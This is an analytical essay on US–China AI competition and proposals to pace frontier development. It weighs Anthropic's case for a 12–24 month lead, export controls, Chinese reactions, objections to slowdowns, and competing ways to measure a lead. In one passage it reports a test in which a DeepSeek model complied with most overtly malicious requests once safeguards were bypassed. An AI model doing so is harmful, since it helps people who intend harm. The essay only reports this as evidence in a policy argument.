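Anthropic made the fullest case for a longer lead in May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. It wants the United States to close loopholes in its export controls, make distillation harder and sell American AI abroad. For example, US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

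The paper gives two reasons why a longer lead would help safety. When companies are nearly level, they feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also expects the United States to have more influence over AI safety in China if it is far ahead. Anthropic argues that American companies are more careful, citing a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about which companies would better control a much more capable system.

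Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it expects to come largely from an advantage in computing power. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Astral Codex Ten equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of about 12 to 25 months, almost exactly Anthropic's target. But by the same conversion, the fivefold advantage of 2024 would give 8 to 17 months, about twice the lead that people measured in 2026. If leads continued to be about half what this conversion predicts, an elevenfold advantage would bring only 6 to 13 months. Copying probably explains some of the difference, so Anthropic needs both its export controls and its measures against distillation to work.

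A target in months is also hard to meet during a takeoff. If AI progress doubles in speed while the ratio of capability stays the same, a lead of 12 to 24 months shrinks to 6 to 12 months, so the United States could miss the target even if it enforced every control perfectly.

A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety only if it is willing to let the lead shrink. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori objects to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that if democracies band together to get ahead, everyone will still have to cut corners. This isn't inevitable, since a leader 18 months ahead could spend a year on safety and still be in front. But Anthropic doesn't promise in its paper to spend any of the lead, and in the good outcome it describes for 2028, the American lead is still growing.

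### Would a wider lead provoke China?

Anthropic thinks an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Bauschard replies that China could see it as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

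The target lead sounds moderate when expressed as 12 to 24 months and more alarming when expressed as a ratio of task lengths. At the recent pace, a country that far ahead would have AI that can do tasks 10 to 100 times as long as its rival's AI can. At the pace of early 2025, the ratio would have been 3 to 11. Chinese planners who think in ratios would therefore see a much larger threat than American planners who think in months. Task length doesn't measure military strength, so we can't infer from either range at what point China would feel endangered.

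China has already objected to proposals that combine a joint slowdown with holding China back. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions on China. State media have their own reasons to oppose export controls, but the two aims are in tension. In his second essay, Amodei still asks for both, but he also welcomes a new US-Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, so the two countries can cooperate on some things while they compete.

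In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Which country a pacing deal suits also depends on what it limits. A shared speed limit suits the United States because it preserves the gap, while a shared ceiling suits China because it closes the gap.

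A wider lead gives the United States more to threaten or offer in negotiations, which is the only effect on negotiations that Anthropic considers. A wider lead also gives China more to lose from a deal that freezes the gap.

### Don't slow down

Several politicians and commentators oppose any slowdown because of China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that the United States has to win the race. Congressman Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, writes that the race depends on smart policy, "not government control". Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, describes American officials who fear China getting even slightly ahead.

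A fear of falling behind "even a little" concerns rank, the simplest measure. Taken literally, it supports a longer slowdown than most other positions, because a country that only has to stay first needs almost no margin and can spend nearly its whole catch-up time on safety. For the United States, that is seven and a half to nine months on the estimates that seem most likely. The desire to keep a large lead is a much better argument against slowing down.

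Opponents of a slowdown could make a strong argument that nobody knows the lead accurately enough to spend most of it. The uncertainty in a top model's index score is worth about five and a half months of progress, and China may have unreleased models, so a sensible leader would keep a buffer. But this argument only limits how long the country should slow down. It would rule out a delay of a few weeks only if the lead were already almost gone. Some measures suggest this, such as the 3% gap in benchmark scores, but that figure doesn't convert into months.

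In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks supporters and opponents of pacing want more similar speeds than they realise. Opponents want AI to go fast, but usually imagine something much slower than a takeoff. Most signers of the July letter want it to go at least that fast, but not vastly faster. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. If Mowshowitz is right, a speed limit set above today's pace might satisfy both sides.

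Other critics suspect that a slowdown would protect whoever is ahead now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Not every large company favours slowing down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, publicly disagreed.

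Whether pacing protects the leading companies also depends on the unit the rule uses. A speed limit keeps every company in its place, and so does a limit set as a share of resources. If each company can use at most 5% of its chips for capability research, one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much. A common ceiling lets followers catch up. Karpf's suspicion is therefore a good reason to look closely at speed limits and shares, but a much weaker objection to ceilings.

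### Slow down from behind

A follower can also give the leader more time by stopping capability work when the leader does, because the capability gap then doesn't shrink while the leader works on safety.

The post *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a follower sometimes does best to stop first, even without an agreement. If it is going to lose anyway, it might as well lose to a leader whose AI is less likely to kill everyone. This is the right choice for the follower if four conditions hold:

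- It can't catch up while both sides keep their present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough by itself to be overtaken.
- The follower would rather survive under the leader than have AI take over.
- Second place brings no reward worth racing for.

Pausing can make sense for the follower even if the leader is unlikely to do the same. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the leader also pauses, and that its pause would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 20 percentage points. The follower's pause then lowers the risk by five points on average, and the follower gives up nothing that it could have won.

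When the follower pauses, the leader should pause too if it would notice the follower restarting, could still beat it after that, and doesn't expect a breakthrough that would change this. It can then stay paused for as long as the follower does.

The argument depends on whether the follower can still finish first, and none of the usual measures shows this. A six-month lead is probably decisive if the leader is four months from the finish, but not if the leader is ten years from it. A ratio or a gap in points is even less informative, because it also leaves out how fast each side is moving.

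Chinese companies don't seem to meet the conditions, because they can sell second-best models and dozens of them would have to stop. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who dreads AI replacing his skills but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would carry on. Liu also says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one researcher, but his reasons match two of the ways the argument can fail. A leader that wants its followers to stop would have to convince them that they'll be treated well if they lose. Racing further ahead could also persuade them that they can't win, but according to the post, this makes the world more dangerous if they keep going anyway.

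### One lead, four descriptions

Suppose a year has passed since Alder could do twelve-hour tasks and Birch four-hour ones. AI progress is now twice as fast, and Alder can do 240-hour tasks and Birch 80-hour ones. Alder's managers want to know whether the company still has time to stop for safety work, and four advisers each describe the same lead.

| Measure | A year ago | Now | What the adviser recommends |
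|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 6 | 3 | Widen the lead before slowing down, because half of it has gone |
| Ratio of task lengths | 3 | 3 | Keep to last year's plan, because nothing has changed |
| Gap in hours | 8 | 160 | Slow down more, because the lead is 20 times as large |
| Gap in index points | 7 | 7 | Keep to last year's plan, because nothing has changed |

All four descriptions are accurate. To turn them into a length of time, each adviser has to propose a required margin. As before, we can assume that Birch repeats Alder's recent progress at the same pace.

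| What Alder has to keep | How far Birch may get | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 115 hours | 1 month |
| A ratio of 1.5 | 160 hours | 1.9 months |
| The eight-hour gap it had a year ago | 232 hours | 2.9 months |
| Five index points | Two points above its present score | 26 days |

Measuring the lead by the gap gives both the longest recommended stop and the shortest, depending on whether the adviser counts it in hours or points. The two advisers who saw no change in the lead since last year recommend stops that differ by a factor of more than two. Both would now have to halve last year's stop, even though the lead is unchanged by their measures.

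Better information about Birch's speed wouldn't settle this. If Birch moved half as fast as Alder did, all four stops would be twice as long, and the advisers would still disagree. Alder needs that information to decide how long to stop, but first it has to find out at what point Birch's progress would harm Alder.

Suppose Alder mainly fears cyberattacks. Each new model finds software flaws that older ones missed, and Alder's customers need two months to fix them before Birch has a model that can find the same flaws. The required margin is then two months, so Alder can stop for one month. If customers learn to fix the flaws in two weeks, Alder can stop for two and a half months, although its lead is unchanged on all four measures.
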